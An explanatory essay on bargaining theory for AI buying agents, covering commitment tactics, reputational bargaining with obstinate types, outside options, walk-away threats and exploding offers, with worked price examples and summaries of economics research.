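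Being immune to fear would not protect an AI agent from Schelling's tactic. Even an agent that ignored tone entirely would pay 95 to a seller who really could not go lower. The tactic works best on an opponent who can be relied on to calculate correctly, and a calm agent fits that description better than a proud or angry person does. There is also some reason to doubt that language models are unmoved by tone, because Zhang and colleagues measured losses to expressive counterparts.

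Calmness does help against false claims, because a calm agent can ask for evidence, notice that the bet has no signature, and wait. The client's protection against a true commitment is the seller's expectation, before she binds herself, that the agent will refuse. Once she has bound herself, refusing costs the client 5 and cannot lower the price.

### Whether an agent can be made not to hear

Schelling described how people can gain an advantage by making sure a message doesn't reach them. A driver who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic may get away with ignoring a signal he has not seen. A spouse arguing over where to have dinner can win by announcing where she is going and hanging up the phone. Schelling observed that a person cannot convincingly promise to forget something, but a mediator can withhold it. He noted that a "computing machine" could do this too, by comparing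 two offers and announcing only whether they were compatible.

A client could filter the seller's messages so that only prices and quantities reach the agent. The agent would then never read about the seller's bet, but the bet would still commit the seller to his price. The offer would stay at 95, and at the end of the talks the agent would still have to choose between 5 and nothing.

To do better, the agent would also have to be unable to respond to the price. Suppose each side can give the machine only one number. The agent enters 80, and the seller enters the lowest price she will take. If her number is 80 or less, the sale goes through at 80. Otherwise there is no sale. A seller who understands the rules and knows the agent's number has no reason to commit to 95, because she would lose a gain of 20. But the agent wins here because it fixed its price first. If the machine allowed repeated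 attempts, the seller could keep entering 95 until the agent raised its number.

The seller also has to know about the filter before she binds herself. Schelling thought soldiers facing a riot should behave so impassively that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through. Otherwise the crowd may commit itself to a threat and then have to carry it out. An agent's filter would have to be just as visible, but a seller cannot easily verify that a program she doesn't control has deleted her messages.

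Blocking the seller's messages can lose a good deal even when the filter works. If her costs have risen and she cannot sell below 85, an agent that has entered 80 and cannot read her explanation will lose a deal worth 15 to the two sides together. She can also bypass the filter by writing to the client that he can have the goods at 95 or not at all, and he may have the power to overrule his agent.

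## When the hardliner may be bluffing

An agent that sees only text can't tell whether a seller is bound or bluffing. An ordinary seller, who would take 80 rather than lose the sale, can profit from that doubt by behaving exactly like an immovable one.

Economists study this tactic under the name "reputational bargaining". Their models include a small chance that a party is an obstinate type, which always makes the same demand, accepts anything at least as good and refuses everything else. It might do this because of pride, a company rule or a program with a fixed minimum. In these models, the other side only has to think it possible that a party is bound to its demand, whereas Schelling's committed seller had to convince the other side that she was.

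### A buyer who is certainly reasonable

A 1991 textbook by Myerson analyses two parties who take turns making offers with no end date and who both lose something from delay. One party is certainly ordinary, while the other has a small chance of being obstinate. Myerson proved that if offers follow one another quickly, the ordinary party gives in almost at once and the other gets nearly its whole demand. This holds however small the chance of obstinacy and whichever side loses more from delay. In the worked example, a seller who asks 95 would gain 35, even if she would gladly have taken 80.

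Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain the logic in their survey of the field, *Reputational Bargaining*. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the seller is obstinate. It would refuse her price of 95 only if it expected her to soften fairly soon. The longer she holds out, the more convinced it becomes that she is obstinate. Eventually it would be sure and accept, so there is a last date by which it gives in.

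That last date turns out to be now. Suppose delay costs each side 10% a week, and consider the day before the last date. The seller can get 35 tomorrow by waiting, which is worth about 34.50 to her today, so any agreement today leaves the client at most 5.50. If she is still holding out with fifteen minutes to go, the client will get barely more than 5 nearly a day late, which is worth about 4.93 to him today. The agent could accept now and get him 5, so waiting makes sense only if there is a nearly 12% chance that she gives way before then.

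The same calculation applies to the last quarter of an hour, then to the last nine seconds, and to ever shorter stretches after that. For waiting to be worthwhile, the chance that she gives way must be more than 10% in every stretch. The chance that she holds out through 29 stretches would then be below 5%. But the agent began by believing there was a 5% chance that she was obstinate and would always hold out. Waiting therefore contradicts the agent's own beliefs, and it has no reason to wait at all. If the two sides could make only one offer a day, they could not divide the time so finely, and the agent could hold out a little.

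An AI agent comes close to being the certainly reasonable party in Myerson's model, because a seller can often rent the same underlying AI model, rehearse against it and see whether it ever turns down 95. If it never does, she knows that the agent is the reasonable party and that she is the possible hardliner, so she doesn't need to prove that she is bound to her demand.

### When the agent may be obstinate too

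The result changes if the seller is also unsure whether the agent will give in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, allowed either side to be obstinate. Suppose the seller insists on 84 and the agent on 76. Some clients may have given their agents a fixed limit of 76, so the seller can't be sure that this agent will move. Each side is demanding 24 of the surplus of 40, or 60%, and would get 16 by giving in.

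Proposing the obvious compromise, 80, would hurt whichever side did it. A seller who offers 80 shows that she is ordinary, because an obstinate seller never would. The agent may still be obstinate, so she is now in the position of Myerson's reasonable party and will have to accept 76 almost at once. Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers often, abandoning the opening demand amounts to surrender, regardless of who offers first or in what order the offers come. Levin (2006) writes in *Bargaining and Reputation*, his lecture notes on their paper, that showing yourself to be rational "basically means admitting defeat". Each side can only wait or yield, so the talks become a war of attrition, in which both lose by waiting and each hopes the other will quit first.

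With delay costing 10% a week, a week of waiting costs the agent about 1.6, a tenth of the 16 it could have by yielding. If the seller yields first, the agent gains an extra 8, so it breaks even on waiting if she yields at a rate of 20% a week. If she were more likely than that to yield, the agent would wait for her, and she would then have no reason to hold out. If she were less likely to yield, the agent would give in immediately, and she would do better never to yield. The contest is stable only when each side yields at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in.

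In general, let a1 and a2 be the two demands as shares of the surplus and r the common discount rate, here 0.1 a week. Party 1 yields at the rate

r(1 − a1) / (a1 + a2 − 1).

The numerator is what party 2 loses by waiting a week when it could have 1 − a1 by yielding now. The denominator is what party 2 gains if party 1 yields instead. With both demands at 0.6, each side's rate is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 0.2 a week.

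The longer a seller holds out, the more likely the agent thinks it is that she is obstinate, because an ordinary seller is increasingly likely to have given in by then. This probability is her reputation, and it equals the starting probability that she is obstinate divided by the probability that a seller would have held out this long. In the example, it grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a week, from 5% at the start to 14% after five weeks, 37% after ten and 100% after fifteen, when every ordinary seller has given in.

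### Who gives in at the start

The agent's reputation grows at the same pace, but if sellers initially put the chance that it is obstinate at only 0.1%, that chance would reach just 2% after fifteen weeks. By then an ordinary agent would be certain that the seller was obstinate and would yield immediately. A seller who expected this would stop yielding shortly beforehand and wait for the agent to yield. The agent would then have no reason to wait, and the pattern would unravel from the end. The pattern can hold only if both reputations reach 100% at the same moment.

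The side less likely to be obstinate therefore has to make up the difference at the outset by sometimes yielding immediately. One in 1,000 such agents is obstinate, compared with a one-in-20 chance for the seller. For the agents that remain to be as likely to be obstinate as the seller, 980 of the 1,000, or 98%, must yield immediately. The seller then expects 23.8 of the 40. The agent expects 16, since yielding at once is as good for it as anything else it could do.

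If the agent is also 5% likely to be obstinate, neither side yields at the start. Each side expects to get 16, and the talks take two and a half weeks on average. Delay destroys 8, a fifth of the surplus. The talks end in a permanent impasse only if both sides are obstinate, which happens once in 400 cases.

In the table, the seller's chance of being obstinate stays at 5% while the agent's varies. The expected gains are for an ordinary seller and an ordinary agent, and the last column is what remains of the 40.

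| Chance that the agent is obstinate | Who yields at once, and how often | Seller expects | Agent expects | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Agent, 98% | 23.8 | 16 | 0.2 |
| 1% | Agent, 80% | 22.4 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | Agent, 50% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 5% | Neither | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | Seller, 50% | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 25% | Seller, 80% | 16 | 22.4 | 1.6 |

As the agent's reputation rises from 0.1% to 5%, the seller loses nearly 8 and the client gains nothing. Matching the seller's reputation removes her gain, but the client benefits only if the agent's reputation exceeds hers. A client thinking of one purchase would therefore have no reason to pay for a reputation that didn't. The agent's reputation still affects what the seller does. She would gain 20 from an even split, so once that reputation passes 2.5%, she would have been better off agreeing to 80 before either side took a position.

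### Asking for less

If she demands 95, as in earlier sections, instead of 84, and the agent still insists on 76, she does much worse, even against an agent with a reputation of only 0.1%. The agent would get only 5 by yielding, so waiting costs it just 0.5 a week. It would gain another 19 if she yielded, so it keeps waiting even if the chance of that is under 3% a week. An ordinary seller who yields that rarely looks almost the same as an obstinate one, so her reputation for obstinacy grows very slowly. It would take 114 weeks to reach certainty, against 82 for the agent's. She now starts behind, and she gives in immediately 57% of the time. She expects 16, compared with 23.8 if she had demanded 84.

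Without that one chance in a thousand, Myerson's result applies and the seller gets her 35. The chance protects the client because an agent that has been offered very little loses very little by waiting. But an 82-week war of attrition is hard to imagine for most goods, and a client who needs them next month is far less patient than assumed here.

The agent also does better by asking for less. Suppose both sides have a 5% chance of being obstinate, the seller asks 84 and the agent insists on 80 instead of 76. The seller now yields at once 45% of the time, because the agent's reputation for obstinacy would otherwise grow more slowly than it needs to relative to hers. The client expects 17.8 instead of 16, the seller expects 20, and delay destroys only about 2. The agent gains less when the seller yields, so she has to yield faster to keep it waiting. The seller loses more by waiting when she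 could accept 80 instead of 76, so the agent has to yield faster still, and its reputation grows faster than hers.

Abreu and Gul consider the limiting case in which obstinate types exist with nearly every possible demand but become very rare on both sides at the same pace. Delay then almost disappears, and the parties divide the surplus according to their patience. Two equally patient parties would settle near 80, as the standard alternating-offers model predicts without obstinate types. An extreme demand that works against an agent known to be reasonable no longer works in this setting.

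### Patience

So far the seller and the client have minded delay equally. A patient party needs less encouragement to wait, so the other side yields more slowly and gains reputation more slowly. Suppose the demands are again 84 and 76, the seller's reputation is 5% and the agent's is 0.1%. When delay costs both sides 10% a week, the agent gives in at once 98% of the time. If delay costs the client only 5% a week, that falls to 60%, and the seller expects 20.8. At 4.3%, the two are evenly matched, although the agent started with a fiftieth of the seller's reputation. At 3%, the seller usually gives in instead, and the client expects 20.8. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the two reputations matter through the ratio of their logarithms, so a modest difference in patience can cancel a large difference in reputation.

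An AI agent doesn't get bored or have other appointments, but this helps its client only where the negotiator's own time was the main limit on waiting. That is true of the thousands of small purchases that a firm would never pay a person to haggle over for weeks. If the client's factory will stop without the goods, the agent's patience doesn't let him wait any longer. A seller can also use a program to do her waiting, and then the client loses the advantage.

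An agreement bonus works like impatience. A bonus of 8 makes the agent act as though yielding were worth 24 instead of 16. It then loses 2.4 from each week's delay, so the seller has to yield at a rate of 30% a week to keep it waiting. If neither side yields, the agent becomes certain after ten weeks that the seller is a true hardliner, while the seller needs fifteen weeks to become certain about the agent. If each side starts with a 5% chance of being a true hardliner, the agent gives in at once 63% of the time, and the seller expects 21 instead of 16.

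Patience matters less when an outside deadline will end the talks. In Fanning's *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines*, neither party knows when the deadline will arrive, and each holds out hoping the other will give in first. When obstinate bargainers with fixed demands are very rare, the split no longer depends on who is more impatient.

### One reputation, many copies

When a person gives in to one seller, the next seller may not hear of it. But an AI agent may be one of thousands of copies of the same model, so sellers who learn how one copy behaves also learn something about the others.

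This could help its clients. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), a set of lecture slides, summarises a standard result about a patient player facing a series of opponents who each play only briefly. If the player always takes the same action, its opponents eventually expect that action and respond to it, so the player does as well as if it could commit to the action in advance. If every copy refused to pay more than 80 and sellers could see the refusals, later sellers would stop asking for more. The early refusals would cost some clients money, though, and each client would prefer his own copy to accept 95 while the others built the reputation. A provider could impose the policy on all the copies, but a client who could choose his own agent's instructions would be tempted to opt out.

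Sharing a reputation across negotiations can also hurt. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) models one central party bargaining with two others at the same time. The central party is either obstinate with both or ordinary with both, and everybody sees every concession. It never does better than it would in two unconnected negotiations, and sometimes does worse.

Suppose one client's agent is bargaining with two sellers, A and B, with a surplus of 40 in each sale and the same 60% demands as before. The chance of being obstinate is 5% for A, 1% for the agent and 0.4% for B. In separate talks, the agent would usually give in to A, while B would usually give in to the agent, so the client would expect 16 from the sale with A and 20.8 from the sale with B. If the talks are linked, the client's expected total falls from 36.8 to 32, because conceding to A would reveal that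 the agent isn't obstinate, and it would then have to concede to B as well. Yielding would now settle both sales, though on bad terms, so waiting costs the agent more because it delays both. B therefore has to yield twice as fast to make waiting worthwhile. This means that B's reputation for obstinacy grows twice as fast as before if it hasn't yielded, and the agent ends up behind. B, the weakest of the three, expects 18.3 instead of 16.

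Linking the talks makes no difference if the agent starts with at least as strong a reputation as either seller. If it starts with the weakest, the client's total stays the same, but some of A's gain passes to B. Keeping the terms secret may not solve the problem. In an extension of the model, the other seller sees that a deal has been reached elsewhere but not who gave in, and that can be enough to make the agent concede.

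The model's central party adds up its gains from both talks. Copies of an AI agent that serve different clients don't share their gains, so a copy that gives in at 95 doesn't bear the harm it does to the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser had in mind governments and their creditors, or a firm facing several unions, where the party that concedes also bears the consequences.

### What people do in the laboratory

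The Abreu-Gul model assumes that players never miscalculate or lose their temper. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) used laboratory experiments to test whether people behave roughly as the model predicts. Participants first chose a demand and then, if the two demands were incompatible, decided when to give in. The experiments included obstinate types with fixed demands, whom ordinary participants could imitate.

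Participants did imitate the obstinate types. The researchers knew what those types demanded, and ordinary participants made the same demands, as the theory predicts. This is the strongest evidence for the theory, since its main claim is that a few real hardliners produce many false ones. The participants had no training in game theory's more intricate reasoning about reputations. However, the experiment made the obstinate types an explicit part of the game, whereas a seller in an ordinary market would have to guess how many there are.

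Other participants did the opposite, opening with demands that already gave the obstinate types what they wanted. A buying agent that opens at 84 because some sellers never take less would be doing the same. It would avoid losses from delay, but it would give every ordinary seller the hardliner's terms.

The results matched the model's general pattern better than its exact amounts. Participants made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts and held out longer before they agreed. In the model, demanding more weakens a party because it gains reputation more slowly, and many participants seem not to have allowed for this. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser instead read the results as a sign that people behave as if there were more obstinacy than the researchers had put in. Either way, a seller who demands too much may hold on, rather than surrender at once as the model predicts, and both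 sides then lose more to delay than the 8 in the example.

Data from real sales suggest the same. On eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers haggle by message, only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement, according to research by Backus and colleagues cited by Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser. Many end without a deal, some after a long delay. Stubbornness won't explain all of these failures, since in some cases no price will have suited both sides, but models in which obstinate types are very rare predict quick agreement nearly every time.

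### How common stubborn types must be

A hardliner can profit from even a small chance that it isn't bluffing. Wolitzky's *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* calculates what a bargainer can be sure of getting when it can assume very little about the other side's beliefs. With a 1 in 10 chance of being committed to its position, it can secure 30% of the surplus, or 12 of the 40. If that chance is a hundred times smaller, at 1 in 1,000, it can still secure 13%, or about 5. These are minimums, and the stronger side gets much more in the equilibrium of the Abreu-Gul game.

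Recent theory makes the predictions less certain by letting stubborn parties choose their demands. Abreu and Gul's obstinate type has a fixed demand, which suits a checkout page but not a political leader. Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025) gives the example of Theresa May, who publicly set out "red lines" before the Brexit negotiations and would have faced a severe backlash at home if she had retreated. Such a party can choose its demand knowing that it won't be able to concede later, while the other side knows only that it may be unable to.

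In Sanktjohanser's model, both parties choose their demands at the same moment. When stubborn parties are rare, almost any outcome is possible. Two equally patient parties who both reason correctly may get half each without delay, or may waste nearly the whole surplus. In one example where 10% of parties are stubborn, ordinary and stubborn parties alike choose at random between demanding a third of the surplus and demanding four-fifths. On a surplus of 40, an ordinary party then expects about 14.8 and a stubborn one 14.5, compared with 20 from an even split. When stubborn parties are very common, the two sides either agree immediately on an even split or remain deadlocked so long that both get next to nothing.

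That range of outcomes depends on assuming that the other side will be certain that anyone who makes an unexpected demand is ordinary rather than obstinate, so the demand gains nothing. If there are also obstinate parties that always ask for exactly half, everybody ends up near the even split as both kinds of obstinate party become rare. A few programs that never accept less than half could therefore steady a market, provided other parties know that they exist.

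In another example from the same paper, the parties who won't move ask for less than those who will. Half of all parties are stubborn, and they ask for a third of the surplus, while the ordinary ones ask for four-fifths. A party that can't retreat has more to fear from a clash, so it chooses a demand the other side can accept. With those shares, the stubborn seller in the worked example would ask about 73 and the ordinary one 92. An agent facing the seller at 92 would have good reason to think she was bluffing, and if it gave in because she sounded immovable, it would probably be conceding to someone who could have lowered her price.

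## Threats to walk away

A seller who won't go below 92 may also threaten to leave unless she gets it. She may mean that someone else will pay her more, so leaving is her best choice. Or she may have no better option and mean that she would rather keep the goods than sell at a price she dislikes. An agent can check the first claim against the market, but it has to judge the second from her behaviour, because that claim is about her resolve.

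### When a rival buyer changes the price

Suppose the seller and the agent are equally patient and would settle at 80, which would gain her 20. If a rival buyer offers her 70, she would gain only 10 by leaving, so the agent should ignore her threat. If the rival offers 85, she would gain 25 by leaving, so the agent has to match him and the price rises to 85. The agent needs to offer no more than a penny above that, because she has no better offer.

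Economists call this the outside option principle. An alternative changes the terms only if it is worth more to a party than bargaining without it would bring. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the principle with the usual method of the time, which gave each party the value of its alternative and split the rest evenly. With the rival at 70, the older method gives the seller her 10 plus half of the remaining 30, a price of 85, so an agent using it would overpay by 5. With the rival at 85, the price is 92.50 and the agent would overpay by 7.50. In the paper's laboratory test, the principle predicted people's deals well compared with the older method.

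A threat to leave is credible only if the person making it has a reason to carry it out. Muthoo gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 and threatens to take a job at £65,000, a threat her employer can safely ignore. He also imagines a policeman who catches a thief with a stolen million and demands a bribe. They settle on half a million however severe the thief's penalty would be, because the policeman would gain nothing by reporting him. The agent should likewise judge the seller's threat by what she would gain from leaving, even if her leaving would be a disaster for the client.

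The principle assumes that talks end only when somebody chooses to end them. Muthoo explains that if talks can also collapse by chance, what each side would be left with affects the price, even if it is small. Suppose a technical fault or a cancelled budget could end the agent's talks at any moment. The seller's fallback of 10 would then affect the price, and two equally patient and equally cautious parties would settle at 85, as in the older method. An agent that can't be relied on to stay in the talks therefore makes a weak rival buyer more useful to the seller.

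Expectations about what follows a failed round matter too. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea (2025) let a seller choose in every round which of two buyers to bargain with. If all three behave the same way in every round, whatever happened before, the price is 80 when the weaker buyer would pay at most 70 and 85 when he would pay at most 85. Without that restriction, any price from 80 to 100 is possible. The seller can get close to 100 if the agent, as the stronger buyer, believes that after a refusal she would haggle fruitlessly with the weaker buyer for a long time. Even when the weaker buyer would pay up to 85, she may get only 80 if both buyers expect her to keep returning to the one she spoke to last, because then they hardly compete.

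Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* shows that an alternative can even hurt the party that holds it, if it pays the other side well. Suppose an old contract with the seller lets the client buy at 95 at any time. If the seller expects the agent to use the contract as soon as she rejects an offer, she has no reason to accept less than 95, and the agent, knowing this, may as well use it. The client then pays 95, when he might have paid 80 without the contract. An even split is still possible if the seller expects the agent to keep bargaining, so a reputation for haste costs the client money here too.

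### Leaving with nowhere to go

A seller without a rival buyer loses 20 by leaving an agent that would pay 80. She might still leave out of pride, because a company rule requires it, or to impress later buyers. Two reasonable parties can also both leave, because if each expects the other to leave after the next refusal, neither loses anything by leaving too. Ponsati and Sakovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, found that when either side may leave after a refusal and get nothing, a range of outcomes is possible, some after long delays.

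In theory, a party that can walk out as soon as the other side refuses its offer has much more power than one that must wait for a counter-offer, because the other side cannot credibly threaten to delay. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, confirmed this in a laboratory experiment, once he accounted for the sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal splits.

### What the client's own alternative does to a hardliner

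In the previous section, the client had no second supplier, and a seller with a small chance of being obstinate could win 35 of the 40 from an agent that was certain to be reasonable. Now suppose that the client can buy elsewhere at 90, which would gain him 10.

Under the outside option principle, this supplier does not affect the bargained price, since the 10 the client would gain from it is less than the 20 he gets from an even split. But it does prevent an ordinary seller from gaining by pretending to be obstinate. If she insists on 95, the client gains 5 by conceding and 10 by leaving, so the agent leaves even if it is certain that she will never move. She does better to show that she is ordinary and bargain, which brings the price back to 80.

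Compte and Jehiel (2002) proved in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* that when leaving is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand, each party reveals that it is reasonable as soon as it can, and seeming obstinate no longer gives an advantage. They reached a similar conclusion for cases where only one party has an alternative and cases where the alternative may appear only later.

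The alternative protects the client only against demands above its price. The supplier at 90 makes it pointless for the seller to demand 95, but if she demands 89, the client gains 11 by conceding and only 10 by leaving. If there is a chance that she is bound to 89, she can still gain by pretending to be when she is not, and the result is again a war of attrition or a quick surrender. A supplier at 82 would lower the limit to 82.

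Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested the theory on 392 people, mostly students, in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some groups, a quarter of each person's partners were robots that demanded 70% and never accepted less, and everyone knew this. In some groups, either partner could also end the game, which paid each of them a third of the sum. With a surplus of 40, a robot seller would ask 88 and leave the client 12, while walking out would give each side 13.3.

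When people could not walk away, 45% opened by demanding exactly 70%, as the robots did. When they could, only 13% did, and the average delay between human partners fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. The option to walk away removed most of the bluffing even though it was worth less than an even split, as Compte and Jehiel's theory predicts.

In groups without robots, the exit made no difference to how often people opened with aggressive demands. About 11% of opening demands were above two-thirds without the exit, and 10% with it. Heggedal and colleagues think that people in these groups had no shared idea of what a stubborn partner would demand, so they had nothing to imitate, but the study did not measure beliefs. If they are right, a client's alternative should deter bluffing most in markets where some sellers are well known for a particular hard line.

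The option to walk out did not make people richer overall, because immediate exits cost about as much as the shorter delays saved. About 18% of games between humans ended with the second player walking out at once, often from an offer that paid more than leaving. The average demand that provoked this was 65%, so the person who left gave up 35% of the sum to take 33%. Leaving also gave the partner only a third, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to dislike of unfair splits. An agent that leaves only when the alternative is better for its client would avoid the loss from such exits, but it would also lose any deterrent effect of being willing to leave in anger.

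Between 10% and 13% of people kept demanding more than two-thirds even though their partners routinely refused. These demands earned them little, and an agent will meet sellers like them even if its policy makes bluffing unprofitable.

A client's freedom to leave may gain him nothing when the seller doesn't know what alternative he has. *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* (Board and Pycia, 2014) models a seller whose buyers can leave in any period, and finds that she keeps charging the monopoly price. Buyers who gain little from her goods leave at once, so she has no reason to cut the price for those who stay. An agent that refuses a price of 95 and keeps talking suggests to the seller that it has no better alternative.

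Buyers do better when either side might be committed to a fixed price. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, finds that when such commitment is rare but could be to almost any price, the seller names a limited price and the buyer accepts or leaves almost immediately. A seller who knew only that buyers value the goods at 100 or more and have alternatives worth less than 20 could ask no more than about 80. Some buyers with good alternatives would still leave when a deal would have suited both sides.

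### An exit as a deadline

A seller who says "84 or I leave on Friday" is threatening both to hold her price and to end the talks. In Ozyurt's *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* (2015), both threats are believable because some negotiators really have to carry them out and ordinary ones can copy them. When only one side can set a departure date, the parties reach a single, efficient agreement, and bargaining power shifts to that side.

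The worked example suggests why. Suppose the agent has insisted on 76, and it is Friday. Paying 84 gains the client 16. If the agent refuses and the seller is bluffing, she stays, which shows that she is ordinary, and gives in at 76, so the client gains 24. If she is not bluffing, the client gets nothing. The agent should therefore refuse only if the chance that she will leave is below a third. Without the deadline, an ordinary agent could wait until it was certain that she was obstinate, so the threat to leave lets her succeed with a much weaker reputation for obstinacy. An agent that gets a bonus of 8 for reaching a deal values paying 84 at 24 and paying 76 at 32, so it gives in once it thinks the chance that she will leave is a quarter.

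A threat to walk away gets its power from the ability to end the talks. Announcing that an offer will lapse is weaker if the talks continue afterwards. In *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, Abreu and Pearce (2007) allowed negotiators to copy many complicated behaviours, such as demands that rise over time. They found that a party could secure almost all of its predicted share by repeating one fixed demand.

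### Threatening to call in a third party

Some sellers threaten to go to court or to an arbitrator instead of to another buyer, but few carry out the threat. *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2024) cites figures showing that 97% of civil lawsuits in the United States end before trial.

In their model, a party with a justified claim issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance, for instance when it finds a lawyer or a piece of evidence. A party with an unjustified claim can bluff by issuing the same ultimatum. The other side then either gives in or lets a third party decide, which goes badly for a bluffer who faces a justified opponent.

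When a seller can go to arbitration and a justified seller would probably have done so by now, each week she doesn't makes the agent think her claim is weaker. Her reputation then grows more slowly than it would without arbitration. This effect can reverse later in the talks if the agent expects bluffers to issue ultimatums more often than justified sellers do, because a week without an ultimatum then counts in her favour. On balance, the option of arbitration may help an unjustified party only if the other side already thinks there is a moderate chance that its claim is justified.

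When nearly everyone is ordinary and justified claims come in many sizes, the option of arbitration can only hurt the seller. If justified sellers get their chance to go to arbitration at a weekly rate higher than her cost of delay, she bargains as if that rate were her cost of delay. For example, if delay costs both sides 10% a week and the chance of arbitration arrives at a rate of 30% a week, she gets a quarter of the surplus instead of half, and the price falls to 70.

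Ekmekci and Zhang note that their ultimatum can also represent an outside option, so their argument can help an agent judge a seller's claims about rival buyers. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the seller has a better offer, and that a seller who had one would have a 30% chance of taking it in any given week. If she is still negotiating after one week, the agent should lower its estimate to 41%, and after five weeks to 14%.

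### Testing a threat to leave

Suppose the agent has offered 80, and the seller says that another buyer will pay 90 and that she will leave unless she gets 91. The agent should first estimate what she would get by leaving, using recent sale prices, how long the goods have been for sale and what she earns by keeping them. It can ignore any rival who would pay less than 80.

The agent then needs to estimate the probability that the rival offering 90 exists. Assume that the seller accepts 80 if she is bluffing and leaves for good if she isn't. Paying 91 gains the client 9, while refusing gains him 20 if she is bluffing and nothing if she isn't, so the agent should refuse if the probability that the rival is real is below 55%. With a bonus of 8 for reaching a deal, the agent compares a sure 17 with a chance of 28, and refuses only if that probability is below 39%. At even odds it pays 91, which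 gains the client 9, although refusing would gain him 10 on average.

Asking for evidence improves those odds and takes little effort. Suppose nine in ten sellers with a real offer would show it on request and a bluffer has nothing to show. If the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the offer is real and the seller produces nothing, that chance drops to 9%. If half of the sellers with real offers keep them confidential, it drops only to 33%, which is still low enough to refuse, even with the bonus. A letter is easy to forge, so the agent should ask for something it can check, such as a public bid or a buyer it can contact. Real evidence also helps the agent, which then knows it has to pay only just over 90 instead of 91.

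An agent with a bonus for reaching agreement may never ask a question that could drive the seller away. If the question has a 10% chance of ending a deal worth 9 to the client, the client's expected loss is 0.90, but the agent counts it as 1.70 because the bonus makes the deal worth 17 to the agent.

While it waits for an answer, the agent can look for other suppliers, which takes a program little effort. *Investing in Outside Options in Bargaining* describes two benefits for an employer who interviews more candidates before settling a wage. He has a fallback if the first candidate insists on too much, and because she doesn't know how good it is, she may ask for less. The search can fail, and finding an alternative doesn't always help. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* describes a seller who is worse off for being able to sell on the open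 market, because buyers who value the goods less can no longer show it by delaying their answer. In the present case, though, with a supplier at 90, the agent should refuse to pay 91 whatever it believes about the rival, because buying at 90 gains the client 10 instead of 9.

The bonus can undo this protection completely. An agent that counts 8 extra for closing with this seller would pay her up to 98, even though the supplier charges 90. A seller who knows this can go back to posing as obstinate, and the effect that Compte and Jehiel described is lost. The client can fix this by changing what the agent's instructions or rewards count as success. If buying from any supplier earns the same credit of 8, paying this seller 91 counts as 17 and buying from the supplier at 90 counts as 18, so the agent leaves.

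The last step is to refuse and let the seller carry out her threat. The agent should leave its offer of 80 open and say so, which makes it easy for a bluffer to come back, but it should not raise the offer when she returns. Abreu and Manea recover the outside option principle under conditions that include the seller never approaching a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail, and an agent that rewards walk-outs gives her that hope. If it adds 3 to its price each time she returns, a week away raises her gain from 20 to 23. If she discounts gains by 10% a week, the 23 is worth 20.70 to her on the day she leaves, which is more than the 20 she would get by staying, so she should leave again.

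An agent with a bonus is likely to offer the departing seller a better price, because it counts the lost sale as a loss of 28 when the client has lost 20.

Waiting too long can also leave the client worse off. With delay costing 10% a week, an even split reached in seven weeks is worth less to the client than buying from the supplier at 90 today. These steps all take time, though, and a seller with no rival buyer can try to prevent them by giving the agent an hour to decide.

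## Artificial deadlines and exploding offers

A seller who gives the agent an hour to decide may be facing a real deadline, which neither of them controls. If the last ship leaves at noon and the client has no use for the goods after that, the surplus of 40 disappears at noon for both sides. More often, the seller picks the deadline herself and says that her price of 90 expires at noon. This deadline is artificial because she could lift it. After noon she would still have the goods, and she would still gain 30 by selling them at 90.

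A real deadline, such as a trial date, pressures everyone. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. An artificial deadline pressures only the side that didn't set it. A seller makes an exploding offer when it sets a deadline that passes before the buyer's agent can learn what other suppliers would charge.

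### Whether the offer will really lapse

An agent that expects the same offer tomorrow can ignore the deadline, get quotes from other suppliers and come back. An exploding offer works only if the agent believes it will expire, so sellers have a motive to invent reasons for the deadline. *Exploding Offers and Buy-Now Discounts* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2011) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who infiltrated a door-to-door vacuum cleaner company that taught its trainees to tell households that company policy forbade a second visit.

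The offer can also lapse without any such policy. Suppose the agent lets the noon deadline pass, finds that nobody else can supply the goods, and returns. The seller can infer from this that the client has no better alternative, so she has reason to ask 99.

Armstrong and Zhou find that if sellers can't commit to a later price, this effect ends all return visits. Suppose returning costs a buyer 1 in time and trouble, and buyers expect to pay 92 if they come back. Only those who value the goods at more than 93 will return, so the seller can charge them 93 without losing any. Buyers who expect 93 will return only if they value the goods at more than 94, and so on until nobody returns. The price of 90 then really was available only until noon, although the seller never committed to that deadline.

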